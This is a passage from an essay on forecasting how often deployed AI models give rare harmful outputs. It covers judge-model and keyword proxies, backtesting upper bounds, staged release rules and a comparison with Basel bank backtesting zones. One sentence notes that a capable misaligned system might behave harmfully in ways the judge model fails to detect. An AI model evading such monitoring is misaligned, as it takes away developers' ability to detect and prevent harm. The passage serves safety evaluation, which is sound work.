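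Angell and colleagues criticise these hand-crafted proxies and instead count any output that a judge model scores at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that the number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, but beyond about 1,000 samples, Llama gave harmful answers to more requests.

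When Jones and colleagues instead counted sampled outputs that contained a key word, many but not all of the tails were still roughly straight. This suggests that the method can work for a broader behaviour, but a forecast for one sentence is still not a forecast of harm. A key word is also a crude test of harm. For chlorine gas the word was "bleach", so a warning against mixing bleach with other cleaning products would count as harmful, while harmful instructions would go uncounted if they never mentioned bleach.

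Judge models also make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might behave harmfully in ways the judge fails to detect. Their experiments did not include long conversations or models that reason before answering.

A tester can include the gap between proxy and harm in the backtest. The forecaster fits the method on the proxy, which is easier to measure, with some allowance for the gap, but the tester scores each interval against judged harm in the held-out set. If the proxy is poor, coverage falls. To limit the work, the tester could sample many outputs only for the queries that rank highest on the proxy and for a random selection of the rest, to catch harmful queries that the proxy ranks low.

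### When a wide interval is enough

For a deployment of a billion queries, the 90% prediction interval in the worked example runs from 0.04 to 0.85. If the developer won't release a model with a worst-query risk above 0.1, this interval is too wide to settle whether to release it, because it includes values both below and above that limit.

A very wide interval can still settle the decision if its upper end is below the limit. The safer model's interval for a billion queries runs from about one in two million to 0.025. The upper end is more than 50,000 times the lower end, compared with about 20 times in the worked example, but the whole interval is below the limit of 0.1. Unfortunately, the rare kind of query invalidates the 0.025 bound, and a forecast that clearly permits release gives the developer little reason to look for such queries.

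In closer cases, more evaluation data can change the decision. For a deployment of 100,000 in the worked example, fitting the top ten scores from 1,000 evaluation queries gives an upper bound of 0.18. Fitting the top 100 scores from 10,000 queries lowers the bound to 0.097, just under the limit, while the central forecast stays at 0.017. Developers can do this calculation before testing. If no plausible result would bring the bound under the limit, they need a larger evaluation set or a smaller release.

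### Turning a coverage record into a release rule

Before seeing the forecast, the developer sets a tolerated rate, then compares it with a one-sided upper bound. Suppose the developer tolerates at most one query in 10,000 with an elicitation probability above 0.01. In the worked example, the central forecast of one in 51,000 meets this standard, but the 95% upper bound of one in 1,900 does not.

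The developer can also use the bound to limit the size of the release. In the worked example, the central forecast of the worst query stays below 0.1 up to about 2.6 million queries, but the 95% upper bound stays below 0.1 only up to about 32,000.

If the bounds failed too often in the backtest, the rule needs a margin for undercoverage. One way to set it is to calculate how far each of the 60 outcomes' scores was above its bound's score (negative if below), then raise the score of every future bound by the third-largest of these values. If the new case resembles the trials, its outcome will exceed the raised bound with probability 3/61, or 4.9%, on average over backtests. For example, if the third-largest value is 0.3, the bound of 0.097 rises to 0.18, and the model no longer qualifies for release.

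The trials don't show whether this margin is enough for longer extrapolations, so the rule also needs a maximum extrapolation factor. With a cap of 100, the developer can still reach a large deployment by releasing the model in stages. A test on 1,000 queries would permit a release for 100,000, measurements on those would permit ten million, and measurements on the ten million would permit a billion. The developer can use the data from each stage to check the previous forecast and make the next one.

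In the example of the rare kind of query, staging would probably not prevent the forecast from failing. The first 100,000 queries would usually contain none of that kind, so the forecast for ten million would be far too low. But the developer would discover this after about five harmful outputs, if monitoring caught them, instead of about 500 in a deployment of a billion. That is a real improvement if the harm is abusive text, but it doesn't help if a single output could be a catastrophe.

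Checks also have to continue within each stage. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and using the fitted line to forecast how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. They expect this to be less vulnerable to changes in the queries, because the forecaster keeps refitting the line to recent ones.

### How bank supervisors use a coverage record

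Bank supervisors have attached consequences to coverage counts since the late 1990s. The *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, an international body of supervisors, applies to banks that calculate their own value-at-risk. Each bank counts its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its daily 99% limit, over about 250 trading days. The count puts the bank in one of three zones, and the zone determines how much the bank must multiply its risk estimate to get the capital it must hold.

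The version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* effective from January 2023 keeps the zones but applies lower multipliers to a different measure of risk. The probabilities in the table come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assumes the days are independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, 2023 | Probability if true coverage is 99% | If 98% | If 97% |
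|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

Under the original framework, a bank in the amber zone (yellow in 1996) has to show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiplier. In the red zone the increase is automatic, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. Banks must document and explain every exception. Under the newer rules, a day with a missing limit or result also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, has to switch to the supervisors' standard calculation.

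The multipliers add a margin to compensate for undercoverage. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% limit is about 1.14 times the 98% limit, so the framework raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.4. The Basel Committee notes that heavier tails may require a larger increase. For elicitation probabilities, adding a fixed amount on the score scale also provides a margin and can't push a bound above 1.

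The rule often misses bad models. If a model's true coverage is 98% instead of the stated 99%, losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should, but the bank still falls in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The Basel Committee says it uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps the risks of accepting a bad model and rejecting a good one both low. It also tests one-day forecasts, although the original capital requirement used ten-day ones, because a bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Supervisors therefore also rely on coverage at a shorter range than the one that matters, but the difference is a factor of ten rather than ten thousand.

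Exceptions also come in clusters. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that large banks' limits were highly conservative before the 2008 financial crisis, and that exceptions were excessive and clustered during it. Supervisors could therefore learn little from a clean record in calm markets about how the limits would perform in the crisis.

It happened again in March 2020. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) count 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter, or 6.3 per bank. A correct 99% limit would average 2.5 per bank in a whole year. The rule would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion during a market crash. US regulators first capped the multipliers and then excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. In Britain, the *Statement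 on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, let firms offset the resulting increase in their capital requirements. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) let firms apply to exclude exceptions that didn't result from faults in their models.

There were good reasons for leniency. Higher capital requirements in a crash can make the crash worse. Abboud and colleagues also found that even the best of their simple benchmark models had six exceptions on a mixed portfolio, which is evidence that the banks' models weren't unusually bad. But the limits still failed in the weeks when they mattered most. A developer deciding whether to trust a bound has to count such failures, even if no other method would have done better.

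Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. Exceptions cost banks money, so banks have a reason to overstate their risk. An AI developer with a low bound can release at once, and the rule does not penalize a later failure unless someone counts it. Banks also have an easier forecasting problem. A one-in-100 loss lies within the range of a year of daily data (an extrapolation factor of 0.4), and every trading day supplies a new outcome without extra testing.

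The same procedure puts the 60-trial backtest of 95% upper bounds in the green zone for up to 5 failures, amber for 6 to 10 and red for 11 or more. With 1,000 evaluation and 10,000 held-out queries per trial, the backtest takes 660,000 queries. A method whose bounds fail 10% of the time, twice the stated rate, would still land in the green zone 44% of the time, so the rule would be about as lenient as the one for banks. The Basel Committee defends its rule as "preferable to a purely judgmental standard", and the same defence would apply here.

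Such a rule can only score forecasts that come with a stated bound, which OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking lacked.
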